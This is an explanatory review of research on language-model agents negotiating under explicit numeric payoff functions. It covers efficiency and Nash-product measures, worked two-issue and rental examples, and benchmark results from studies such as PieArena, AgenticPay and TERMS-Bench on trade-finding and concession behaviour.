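# How language-model agents negotiate when given explicit payoffs

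## What counts as a good deal when payoffs are stated in numbers

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as words. In a negotiation it can make an offer, accept one or walk away. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold on behalf of about seventy people. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. To judge whether those deals were good, one would have to know what each item was worth to each side, and people rarely put that into exact figures.

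Researchers give each agent a payoff function, a numerical rule that sets how much each possible deal is worth to it. Because they know both sides' payoff functions, they can calculate the best available deals and measure how far the agents fell short of them. The agents might use the numbers to find deals that capture all the available shared gains, or they might politely settle for easy compromises. Telling these apart takes care because "a good deal" can mean several different things.

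### How an experiment runs

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) includes its instructions in full, and its set-up is typical. Two copies of a model play a hiring manager and a job candidate, who must settle seven issues, including salary, starting date and vacation. Before the conversation begins, each copy reads a system prompt (its standing instructions) containing a secret payoff table with points for every option on every issue. The prompt also gives a fallback value, which is what the agent gets if there is no deal and so the least it should accept. Each side's fallback is worth 4,500 points, because the manager has another applicant and the candidate has another offer. Negotiation textbooks call such an alternative the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The prompt instructs the agent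 to maximise its own points and never to reveal the table.

The agents then take turns. Each turn consists of a message in ordinary language and a proposal in a fixed format that a computer can read. The other agent may accept, make a counteroffer or take its fallback. If the agents agree, each one's payoff is the sum of its points for the chosen options. For a deal x that picks option x₁ on the first issue, x₂ on the second and so on up to the last issue, m:

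U(x) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₘ(xₘ)

where sᵢ is the agent's column of points for issue i. Nearly all of these experiments use an additive formula like this one. It assumes that the issues do not interact, so that ten days of vacation are worth the same to the candidate at any salary.

The two sides have different payoff tables, so both can gain by trading one issue for another. The earliest starting date is worth 4,000 points to the manager, while the latest is worth only 1,200 to the candidate. The longest vacation is worth 4,000 to the candidate, while the shortest is worth only 1,200 to the manager. If they meet in the middle on both issues, each gets a total of 2,600 points from the two. If the manager gets the earliest date and the candidate gets the longest vacation, each gets 4,000. In this kind of trade, called logrolling, each side gives way on an issue that matters less to it in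 return for one that matters more.

Other studies word the payoffs differently, which sometimes affects how their results can be interpreted. The prompt in *MASTraceBench* (2026) defines the payoff as the number of items an agent receives times its value for each, sets the payoff for no agreement at 0 for both agents, and requires the agent to calculate its payoff before every decision. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tell their agents that the fallback value is "a floor, not a target" and let them decide how far above it to press. But they also tell some agents to act as a pragmatic deal-maker who is willing to give up points to reach a deal. Such an agent is following its prompt when it settles early, so its soft bargaining is not evidence of how the model negotiates without that instruction.

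Another reason to check whether agents use the numbers at all is that nothing in the program requires a language model to add them up. Older negotiation software calculated its moves from an explicit payoff function. With language models, the payoff function is often only implied by the prompt, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) observe in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. A payoff table makes the numbers explicit again, but only as text.

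Long before language models, teachers of negotiation used role-plays with points, such as the six-party game about a deepwater port that Susskind (1985) described in *Scorable Games*. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural networks in *Deal or No Deal?*. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people with private values divided books, hats and balls, and trained models to do the same.

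### Two issues, four deals

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), a University of Oxford study, gives a small example that is enough to define all the measures. Two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. Agent 1 values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. Suppose both get nothing without a deal.

Suppose agent 1 receives a units of A and b units of B, and agent 2 receives the rest. Agent 1's payoff is then 2a + b, and agent 2's is (100 − a) + 2(100 − b), or 300 − a − 2b. The total is 300 + a − b, so it rises by one point for each unit of A that goes to agent 1 and each unit of B that goes to agent 2. It peaks at 400, when each agent gets all of the issue it values more.

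The joint surplus of a deal is the parties' combined gain over their fallback values. Efficiency is that surplus as a share of the largest surplus available. The Nash product is the parties' gains multiplied together. It is high only when the surplus is large and divided fairly evenly. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off.

| Deal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Joint surplus | Efficiency | Nash product | Pareto-efficient? |
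|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues split evenly | 150 | 150 | 300 | 75% | 22,500 | No |
| Each takes the issue it values more | 200 | 200 | 400 | 100% | 40,000 | Yes |
| Agent 1 takes all of A and half of B | 250 | 100 | 350 | 87.5% | 25,000 | Yes |
| Agent 1 takes everything | 300 | 0 | 300 | 75% | 0 | Yes |

The even split fails the Pareto test because both agents could still gain from a swap. If agent 1 trades one unit of B for one unit of agent 2's A, each agent gives up a unit worth 1 point to it and receives one worth 2. Such swaps remain possible as long as agent 1 holds some B and agent 2 holds some A.

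In the third deal, no mutually beneficial trades remain. Agent 1 already has all of A, so agent 2 has nothing to offer that agent 1 values more than agent 2 does. Giving agent 2 any more of B would lower agent 1's payoff. The deal is therefore Pareto-efficient, although its total is 50 points below the maximum and agent 2 would much prefer the even split. The same is true of the fourth deal, which has the same total as the even split. A results table that reported only efficiency would show 75% for both the fourth deal and the even split, so a reader could not tell which was a compromise and which heavily favored one agent.

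This changes if the agents can also pay each other, with a unit of money worth one point to both. Starting from the third deal, agent 1 could sell its 50 units of B to agent 2 for 75. Agent 1 would give up 50 points and receive 75, ending with 275. Agent 2 would gain 100 points and pay 75, ending with 125. Both would be better off, so the third deal is no longer Pareto-efficient. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of this kind for simulated shopping and renting. The price is subtracted from the buyer's payoff and added to the seller's, so it moves surplus between them without changing the total. With such payments, a two-party deal is Pareto-efficient exactly when its joint surplus is the largest possible, which was not the case in the table.

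Changing the fallback value can also change how the same deal is rated. If each agent could get 120 points elsewhere, the even split would yield a surplus of only 30 points each, or 60 in total, out of a possible 160. Its efficiency would drop from 75% to 37.5%. The third deal would become a below-fallback agreement, in which a party accepts less than it would get without a deal, because agent 2 would receive 100 points when it could have had 120.

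Studies calculate efficiency differently, so their percentages are not always comparable. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on business-school cases, subtracts the fallback values before calculating efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao divide the total value by 400. The two methods give the same result when the fallbacks are zero, but even then the worst possible division of all the units, in which each agent gets the issue it values less, scores 50%.

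Neither agent has been told to maximise the total. Agent 1 is instructed to maximise its own points, and its principal, the person or organisation it negotiates for, would rather have 250 than 200. The researchers judge deals by joint surplus, but an agent that wins a lopsided deal has done its job. The even split is harder to justify because it gives both principals 50 points fewer than the second deal, which is a failure for each of them under any reading of "maximise your points".

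### Why the agreement rate is not enough

The agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in any deal, is the easiest measure to count, but it can be badly misleading about the quality of the deals. In Sarker and colleagues' games, five parties vote on a package, four votes carry it, and one party secretly tries to prevent any agreement. When GPT-5.4-Mini used step-by-step reasoning in the baseline condition, its agreement rate fell from 99.5% to 95.5%. But the rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its fallback value, also fell, from 67.8% to 14.7%, and the honest parties' average surplus rose from about 5 points to about 16.

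When no deal can beat both sides' fallback values, the right agreement rate is zero. Zhu and colleagues screened models with a property sale of this kind and kept only those that reliably walked away. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of price negotiation, also rejects a single agreement rate as the measure of performance, because it treats what happens without a deal as part of the bargaining problem.

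A model that reaches fewer but better deals may not score higher overall. Lewis and colleagues compared a model trained only to imitate human dialogue with one that had also practised against another model and planned ahead. In talks with people, the imitator reached agreement 76.5% of the time, and 66.2% of its deals were Pareto-efficient. The planner struck better deals, 82.4% of them Pareto-efficient, but reached agreement only 57.2% of the time. With failed talks counted as zero, the imitator averaged 4.7 out of 10 and the planner 4.6.

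Evenness is a separate matter again, and bargaining over a single price shows it in isolation. Say a seller's reservation price, the least it should take, is 40, and a buyer's, the most it should pay, is 80. Every price in between gives a joint surplus of 40, and every one is Pareto-efficient. All that remains is the division. Erdogan and colleagues score it with a Nash product scaled to run from 0 to 1:

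W = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

where p is the price, v the buyer's value and c the seller's cost. A price of 60 scores 1, a price of 70 scores 0.75, and a price of 79 about 0.1. This is a reasonable measure of balance, but a high score here cannot reveal any talent for finding trades, because there are none to find. For that an experiment needs at least two issues, or some other way for the total to vary.

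### What value creation and shallow politeness would look like

The agents' earlier offers are often better evidence of how they reached a deal than the deal itself, as the two-issue example shows.

Suppose agent 1 opens by asking for everything, then makes concessions, which are moves from its previous offer toward the other side's position. If it gives up A and B in equal amounts, it loses 3 points and agent 2 gains 3 for each unit of both. After fifty such steps, each agent has 150 points. Each offer was better for agent 2 than the last, but the total stayed at 300. If agent 1 instead gives up only B, it loses 1 point and agent 2 gains 2 for each unit. After 100 units, each agent has 200 points. Agent 1 has conceded 100 points instead of 150, and agent 2 is also better off.

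Cooperation that creates value should be visible in the offers. The agents hold firm on the issues that matter most to them and concede on others, the joint surplus rises from one offer to the next, and the final deals lie near the maximum and above both fallback values. If the agents are merely polite and make shallow concessions, they would instead move by similar small steps on every issue, the joint surplus would stay flat, and they would accept a deal in the middle early. Warm language can accompany either pattern, so the messages alone are not enough to tell them apart.

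Erdogan and colleagues score the best offer made during a negotiation separately from the final deal. If the best offer reached only 75% of the maximum, the agents never found the trade. If it reached 100% and they still settled at 75%, they found the trade but let it go, which presumably needs a different remedy. They also count "extractive" counteroffers, which raise the proposer's own gain while lowering both the counterpart's gain and the total. For example, if agent 1 answered the 200–200 proposal by also demanding half of B, it would gain 50 points and agent 2 would lose 100. Low efficiency can come from this sort of greed as easily as from excessive niceness, and readers can't tell which from the final total alone.

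Requiring 100% efficiency is too strict a standard. The agents usually cannot see each other's payoff tables, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that private information can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. People also fall short of 100%. Zhu and colleagues gave a job-offer game to 23 pairs of business students at the end of a negotiation course, and their average efficiency was 87.4%.

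A stronger test is to change the payoffs and see whether the agents' behaviour changes too. If both agents valued A and B at 1.5 points a unit, every full division would total 300 points, and splitting each issue evenly would be Pareto-efficient. An agent that uses its own payoff function and learns something about its counterpart's should readily split the issues evenly in that game and avoid doing so in the original one, while an agent that splits evenly out of habit will do so in both.

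## Finding trades that benefit both sides

Two agents can split every issue evenly without learning anything about each other. To do better, they need to know where their priorities differ, but in these experiments both are usually instructed to keep their payoffs secret. Much of the skill in a multi-issue negotiation is finding those differences without disclosing the payoffs.

### How a negotiator finds a trade

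A negotiator starts by inferring what its counterpart values, either by asking or by watching the offers. A job candidate who refuses to move on the starting date but readily gives up vacation days probably cares more about the date. The negotiator then proposes a package that trades at least one issue for another. When the reply comes, the negotiator adds up its own payoff and compares the new package with the best one so far.

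In Sehgal and colleagues' job-offer game, the manager and the candidate want the same thing on some issues. An agent that assumes their interests are opposed may settle on a midpoint that neither side wants, or demand something in return for "conceding" what it also wants. People often make this mistake. A meta-analysis of 32 studies, cited in Yang and Nyarko's *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), found that parties who wanted the same outcome on an issue failed to choose it in one out of five agreements. People also hide facts that would reveal a beneficial trade, because both sides share the gain from disclosure but only the side that discloses bears the risk. For example, a seller may charge more if the buyer admits to an urgent deadline.

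Differing beliefs can also make a trade possible. In a licensing case from PieArena, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, an inventor is more confident than a firm that a regulator will approve an invention. Suppose the inventor puts the chance at 60% and the firm puts it at 10%. The inventor then values a $100,000 bonus payable only on approval at $60,000, while the firm expects it to cost $10,000. If the bonus replaces $30,000 of the upfront payment, both expect to gain.

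### Quick agreements and missed trades

Liu and colleagues built the benchmark AgenticPay to test whether agents find such trades in everyday commerce. Its 160 tasks are split evenly among online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each. The agents see pictures and descriptions of real products and negotiate a contract covering price and service terms such as delivery speed, return policy or lease length. Each agent has private weights that determine how many dollars each term is worth to it.

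With V for the buyer's base value, C for the seller's base cost and p for the price, the payoffs are:

U_buyer = V − p + (buyer's value for the terms)

U_seller = p − C + (seller's value for the terms)

Adding the two sides' payoffs cancels the price p, so the price can only redistribute the joint surplus. A service term can raise the joint surplus when it is worth more to one side than it costs the other.

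In a hypothetical rental negotiation, a tenant values an apartment at $1,500 a month and the landlord's cost is $1,300, so renting it creates a joint surplus of $200. They can extend the lease by up to 12 months, and each extra month costs the tenant $10 in lost flexibility but is worth $25 to the landlord. The landlord can also include utilities, which costs $40 and is worth $60 to the tenant. Extending the lease by the full 12 months adds $180 to the joint surplus and including utilities adds $20, doubling it to the maximum of $400.

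Liu and colleagues score a deal by dividing each side's payoff by the largest joint surplus to get that side's share. They then calculate a quality term, the scaled Nash product Q = 4 × buyer's share × seller's share.

| Rent | Extra months | Utilities included? | Tenant's payoff | Landlord's payoff | Surplus obtained | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | 0 | No | $100 | $100 | 50% | 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
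| $1,400 | 12 | Yes | $40 | $360 | 100% | 4 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.36 |
| $1,240 | 12 | Yes | $200 | $200 | 100% | 4 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 1 |

The deal in the top row sets the rent halfway between the two limits and gives each side the same gain. But the tenant and landlord could both double that gain if the tenant accepted the longer lease in return for utilities and $160 off the rent.

The benchmark's main measure, GlobalScore, gives 20 points for any valid deal and up to 80 more in proportion to Q, then takes off 1% for each round after the first. If the tenant and landlord signed the top-row deal in round five, they would score about 38. The best of the five models averaged 42.3.

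| Model (playing both sides) | GlobalScore, all tasks | Timeouts | One buyer, one seller | Markets with more parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 0.6% | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 3.1% | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 7.5% | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 25.1 | 5.7% | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 8.2% | 31.5 | 20.0 |

The deals the agents signed captured on average only 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint surplus. A shortage of time cannot be the reason, because the agents rarely ran out of rounds. They had 20 and used between 3.2 and 6.6 on average, depending on the model.

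At most 8.9% of any model's deals were both balanced and close to the maximum surplus, even though a fully efficient deal counted as balanced with a split as uneven as 72 to 28. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum most often, in 21.2% of its deals, but only 8.5% of its deals met both criteria. GPT-5.4 came close in just 14.5% of its deals, and 8.1% met both. Finding the trade and dividing the proceeds evenly seem to be separate problems, and neither goal was in the agents' prompts. In the prompts, the buyer was looking for a good deal and the seller was maximising profit "while being reasonable".

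Some deals left a party with less than its fallback value. When Liu and colleagues counted these deals and failed negotiations as zero, InternVL3-38B's average surplus fell to 29% of the maximum and GPT-5.4's to 41%. Timeouts are far too rare to explain drops of that size, so a good share of the agreements probably left a party below its fallback.

The pattern held in several checks. Repeating the suite with three random seeds changed the scores by only a point or two. Liu and colleagues also rescored the same contracts with the service terms worth half as much, worth one and a half times as much, or subject to diminishing returns. Every model stayed far below the ceiling, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook Gemini under diminishing returns.

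Average scores fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in larger markets. This drop is an imperfect measure of how well agents trade across issues, because the benchmark compares each deal in a market with the best surplus that any buyer and seller could have produced together. An agent therefore also loses points for picking the wrong partner. The two open-weight models lost 7.7 and 11.5 points, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less than two.

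### Knowing the counterpart's priorities without using them

Before every message, an AgenticPay agent writes a private note about its counterpart. When Liu and colleagues removed this note from Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, the model's score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. Even with the note, the model misses most of the available quality. A more elaborate method, in which the agent simulates its counterpart's replies to several candidate moves, added only 1.4 points on a subset of 32 tasks.

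The note's design may be one reason. It has fields for the counterpart's reservation price, the counterpart's tactic and the agent's own plan, but none for which service terms the counterpart cares about. This directs the agent's attention to the price, the only part of the contract that cannot increase the surplus.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent is told its counterpart's priorities. Two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, the prompt gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted, with advice on exploiting it. The study ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

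The agents' private reasoning showed that they had registered the information. A separate language model read this reasoning and checked each belief against the counterpart's five largest weights. The accuracy of agents that had the list passed roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. Before any offer, one buyer correctly noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service.

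But giving the list to the seller alone did not produce the expected gain for the seller. On a scale where 0 is the fallback and 1 is the agent's ideal deal, the seller's average payoff fell from 0.446 to 0.402, a drop small enough to be chance, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The buyer's gain was almost identical when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1.

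To see where the advantage went, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They measured how far the agent had moved toward what it believed its counterpart wanted, and how far it had moved its own top priorities in its favour:

c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

g = (1/K) Σ s × Δ

Δ is the change in the offer on one term. In the first formula, d is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent believes its counterpart prefers. In the second, s is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent itself prefers, and the sum runs over its K most important terms. A seller that adds free accessories and raises the price in return has a positive c and a positive g, while one that only adds the accessories has a positive c but gains nothing. In the experiment, g was typically near zero or negative whenever c was positive, so the agents were conceding without getting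 much in return.

When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the final contract gave the buyer its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior did not get a higher price in return, with a difference of under $1,000. The final price followed the first price either side mentioned much more closely than it followed either side's weights.

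The researchers then required both agents to fill in a template before every offer, naming something to concede and something to demand in return. The individual offers were sensible, but they didn't build on each other. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance on its old car. The seller replied by offering free accessories in exchange for cutting the allowance back to $5,000, which undid the buyer's trade. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the average distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. Failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, but this is weak evidence of harm, because the failure rate for uninformed agents without a template was 13% in one experiment and 5% in the other.

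These results reflect worse on the agents' ability to claim value than on their ability to create it. Giving both sides the list cut the distance between their deal and the nearest Pareto-efficient one from 0.084 to 0.053. The information therefore helped the pair find better trades, even though the agent holding it did not profit.

The instructions also made trading harder than necessary. Agents were told to leave out terms that had not yet come up, were asked for a complete deal only from the sixth turn, and were warned, "Don't let perfect be the enemy of good." They saw their own preferences only as lists of "critical", "important" and "flexible" items, without exact weights. An agent with that list can tell that price matters more than colour, but it cannot calculate whether a cheaper car with slower delivery beats the last offer. The study is therefore good evidence that models can have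 correct information about what a counterpart wants and fail to use it, but weaker evidence about agents with an exact payoff function.

### Agents that match business students

PieArena does give agents exact payoffs, and its results are much more favourable. In a job-offer case called SnyderMed, Zhu and colleagues had two copies of each model negotiate 20 times, with up to six rounds each time. Among valid deals, the GPT-5 pair obtained an average of 96.0% of the largest possible joint surplus, the Gemini 3 Pro pair 95.3% and the Grok 4 pair 94.3%. All three scored significantly higher than the business students, who averaged 87.4%.

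This was not true of frontier models in general. Of the 13 models tested, four were statistically indistinguishable from the students and six were significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.4%. Claude Opus 4.5's efficiency varied little between negotiations, which is consistent with it reaching much the same compromise every time.

SnyderMed is the only PieArena comparison scored by the size of the joint surplus. When different models play each other, the ranking depends on the share each one takes. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest estimated skill in the multi-issue games, although the leading models were too close to tell apart. It could claim a good share of the surplus against other models and still leave a fifth of the surplus unclaimed when bargaining with a copy of itself.

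The games between GPT-5 and students also measure how much of the surplus each side took. GPT-5 took 60.3% in a property sale, but price was the only issue, so the two sides had no trades to find. In a second job-offer case, students took 53.8%, and their lead over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance. The students had just been coached on multi-issue bargaining, and GPT-5 had extra software to help it plan. With only 40 negotiations, the analysis can rule out a large gap between students and GPT-5 but not a small one.

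PieArena also tested whether agents can do the arithmetic needed to compare packages. At the end of each multi-issue game between different models, the agents had to state their own payoff from the deal. GPT-5.2 was right every time, GPT-5 in 99.6% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 5.4%. Models with better arithmetic did not always reach more efficient deals. o4-mini-high was right 95.8% of the time and averaged 78.0% efficiency in SnyderMed, while Grok 3 was right 15.3% of the time and averaged 85.4%. Apparently an agent can recognise a better package without knowing its exact value, and may fail to think of the best one even if its arithmetic is good.

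The planning software helps show which step limits a model's performance. Before each message, one module records the offers so far and infers the counterpart's priorities. It marks an issue as important if the counterpart keeps resisting on it and unimportant if the counterpart concedes early. A second module plans the next move by looking for issues that matter little to the agent and a lot to its counterpart. It also resists any offer worse than the best one the counterpart has already made.

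With both modules, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80.0% to 90.3% and Grok 3 from 85.4% to 96.2%, although Grok 3's arithmetic was no better than before. No model remained significantly below the students. Zhu and colleagues also tested 12 of the models with the record-keeping module alone. Three improved significantly, compared with six with both modules. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 3 improved significantly only with planning, which suggests they mostly needed help turning information into an offer. This fits what Cosentino and colleagues saw in the car sale. Their template did not help, perhaps because it prompted for a new trade each turn, while the PieArena planner works from a running record of offers and its previous plan.

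Models also seem able to arrange trades between other people. Yang and Nyarko recruited 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. After some of the pairs had reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both sides accepted 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price but added other terms, which the participants' own agreements almost never contained. As a negotiator in SnyderMed, the same model averaged 80.5%, significantly below the students. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the participants had no payoff table and their price-only deals left much room for improvement. But as an intermediary, GPT-4.1 could ask both sides what they wanted, and they had little reason to hide it once the price was fixed.

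### Why the verdicts differ

The difference between AgenticPay's poor results and GPT-5's strong results in PieArena must come largely from the tasks and how the researchers ran them, not from older or weaker models. AgenticPay tested GPT-5.4, which is later than GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is later than Gemini 3 Pro.

The studies use different benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues compare agents with people, while Liu and colleagues compare them with a calculated maximum, and nobody knows how well business students would do on the same contracts. GlobalScore also penalises uneven deals, which SnyderMed's measure does not. This penalty cannot fully explain the difference in results, because the joint surplus in AgenticPay is low even before accounting for how the agents divided it.

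The games may also differ in how much an easy compromise earns. Even the weakest model in SnyderMed averaged 75.4%, so a mediocre deal there seems to capture most of the surplus. In the rental example above, a deal that ignores the service terms captures half. Comparing the percentages directly would require knowing what a simple midpoint deal earns in each benchmark.

AgenticPay is also harder. Its agents must interpret pictures, many of them deal with several parties at once, and each response is limited to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which may leave little room to work through alternatives. PieArena kept the default reasoning settings. Before its main experiment, it required most models to complete six SnyderMed negotiations without making an invalid deal or one worse than their fallback. This screening favoured reliable negotiators but did not select for large surpluses.

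The results suggest that some models can find nearly all the available trades in a self-contained case with exact payoffs, but cannot reliably do the same with messier contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these experiments. These models may well do better, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that more capable models realised more of the surplus and more reliably avoided deals worse than walking away.

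## Conceding and accepting offers

An agent that receives an offer can accept it, hold to its last offer, make a concession or walk away. In Liu and colleagues' marketplace, the agents signed after an average of three to seven of their 20 rounds, leaving a third or more of the joint surplus unclaimed. They may have given in too early. Bargaining over a single price is a good test of this, because there are no trade-offs between issues to find.

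### When a concession is worth making

Suppose a seller with a reservation price of 40 is asking 70. If it thinks the buyer has a 50% chance of accepting and will otherwise leave, the offer is worth 15 points on average, half of the 30-point gain. Cutting the price to 60 reduces the gain to 20. If the cut raises the chance of acceptance to 90%, the new offer is worth 18 points and the concession is justified. If it raises the chance only to 70%, the new offer is worth 14, and the seller should keep asking 70.

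With r for the seller's reservation price and q(p) for the chance that the buyer accepts a price p, moving down from p to p′ makes sense when:

q(p′) × (p′ − r) > q(p) × (p − r)

If a buyer has offered 60 and will leave if refused, a seller whose limit is 40 should hold out for 70 only if its chance of getting 70 is better than two in three. If the buyer would keep the offer open, the seller can try for 70 without risking the 60. An agent that accepts the first offer above its limit acts as though any refusal would end the talks.

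A concession is shallow if the agent gets nothing in exchange, if holding its position would have been worth more to it, or if it concedes only to close the deal. An unreturned concession is easy to spot in the offers, but it is weak evidence by itself because it may still have raised the chance of a deal. To tell whether holding would have been worth more, researchers need to know how the counterpart would have responded.

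### Firmness against a scripted counterpart

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a program as the counterpart. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, an agent buys or sells over up to ten rounds. The program has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A language model words the program's moves but does not choose them. All 13 models are tested in the same 1,800 situations, so differences in the prices they get come from the models.

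The prompt gives the agent its payoff formula, tells it to maximise its expected payoff and advises it to concede gradually. It does not assign a personality, and a personality could itself affect when an agent accepts an offer.

In the 1,200 situations where a deal can benefit both sides, the main score is the agent's share of the joint surplus, with failed talks counted as zero. Zhang and colleagues call this "surplus efficiency", although the price only divides the surplus. The score equals the agreement rate multiplied by the average share in completed deals. These two factors distinguish agents that fail to reach deals from agents that accept too small a share. Other measures cover deals made when none should be possible, the accuracy of the agent's guesses about its counterpart, and rule violations.

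| Agent | Agreement rate | Share in completed deals | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| Simple program, 30% concessions | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Simple program, 1% concessions | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% |
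| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

There is good evidence that Doubao, a ByteDance model, conceded too early. It almost never missed a deal, but it took 17 percentage points less of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same counterparts. When it opened as the seller, its negotiations lasted an average of 2.1 rounds, compared with 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.0 for GLM-5.1. The counterpart never walks away before round five, and after that only in response to an offer beyond its limit. Holding firm for a few more rounds would therefore have carried little risk, although Doubao could not have known that.

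It may also overstate how much an agent loses by being generous. The program responds to large recent concessions by making smaller ones itself, especially when its stance is aggressive, whereas a person might reciprocate.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, walked away from nearly half of the negotiations in which a deal was possible. It did worse than all three simple programs, which concede a fixed 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their reservation price with each offer. The 1% program barely moved its own price, but it still ended up with a small share because nearly all its deals closed when it accepted the counterpart's price.

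Firm bargaining loses some deals. GLM-5.1 bargained harder as a seller than as a buyer, and it reached agreement 90.2% of the time as a seller but always did as a buyer. Its share in completed deals was 11.5 points higher as a seller, which more than made up for the lost deals. Twelve of the 13 models took a larger share when selling than when buying.

The agents were much better at observing their limits. In the 600 situations where no price could satisfy both sides, the 13 models agreed only once in 7,800 negotiations to a deal worse than their fallback, whereas such deals were common in Sarker and colleagues' five-party games. But GLM-5.1, one of the firmest bargainers, made offers worse than its own limit in 4% of these negotiations and avoided a bad deal only because the counterpart refused. These offers are the clearest cases of agents conceding just to reach a deal. Most models also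 left it to the counterpart to end the talks. Claude Opus 4.6 walked away in only 6% of these negotiations, while Kimi K2.6 did so in about half.

The ranking stayed fairly similar when Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products. Across the 11 models they retested, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.90.

### Four price sequences

Zhang and colleagues sort the models into five bargaining styles. "Anchor-and-hold" models such as Claude Opus 4.6 open high and concede slowly, while "anchor-and-concede" models such as Doubao open high and concede quickly. Gemma 4 is "balanced", GPT-5.4 is an "accepter" and GPT-4o-mini is a "refuser".

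The model is the seller in every example in the table below. Its share is the final price minus its own limit, divided by the difference between the two limits. For Claude Opus 4.6, this is (79 − 49.6) / (82.6 − 49.6), or 89%.

| Style and model | Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Seller's offers | Result | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-and-hold, Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.6 | 82.6 | 88, 83, later 79 | Buyer accepts 79 | 89% |
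| Balanced, Gemma 4 | 43.6 | 72.7 | 75, then 68 | Buyer accepts 68 | 84% |
| Accepter, GPT-5.4 | 17.8 | 29.7 | From 55 down to 34.9 | Seller accepts 29.72 | About 100% |
| Refuser, GPT-4o-mini | 30.9 | 51.6 | 90 | Seller walks away | No deal |

The prices show that GPT-5.4, the seller, took the whole surplus in this example, although the paper gives its share as about 0. It accepted 29.72, the most the buyer could pay. Its earlier concessions, from 55 to 34.9, gave up nothing it could have had, because the buyer could not have accepted any of those prices. This example is therefore not evidence of weak bargaining, though GPT-5.4's average share of 53.5% is.

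The label "accepter" also exaggerates how much GPT-5.4 differs from the other models. It closed about 32% of its deals by accepting the counterpart's price, against 30% for Kimi K2.6 and 22% for Claude Opus 4.6. (The paper's text defines this rate as the share of deals in which the counterpart accepted the model's price, but its counts of who accepted support the reading used here.) Doubao accepted least often, in 19% of its deals, but still took the smallest share of any model except GPT-4o-mini because its own offers were too generous and the counterpart readily accepted them.

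No model changed style across the six types of counterpart. That makes the styles look like stable habits, at least under one prompt.

### Uncertainty or a wish to agree

An agent may concede because it doesn't know how far the other side will go, or because it responds to friendly or forceful language. Two further experiments by Zhang and colleagues help separate these causes.

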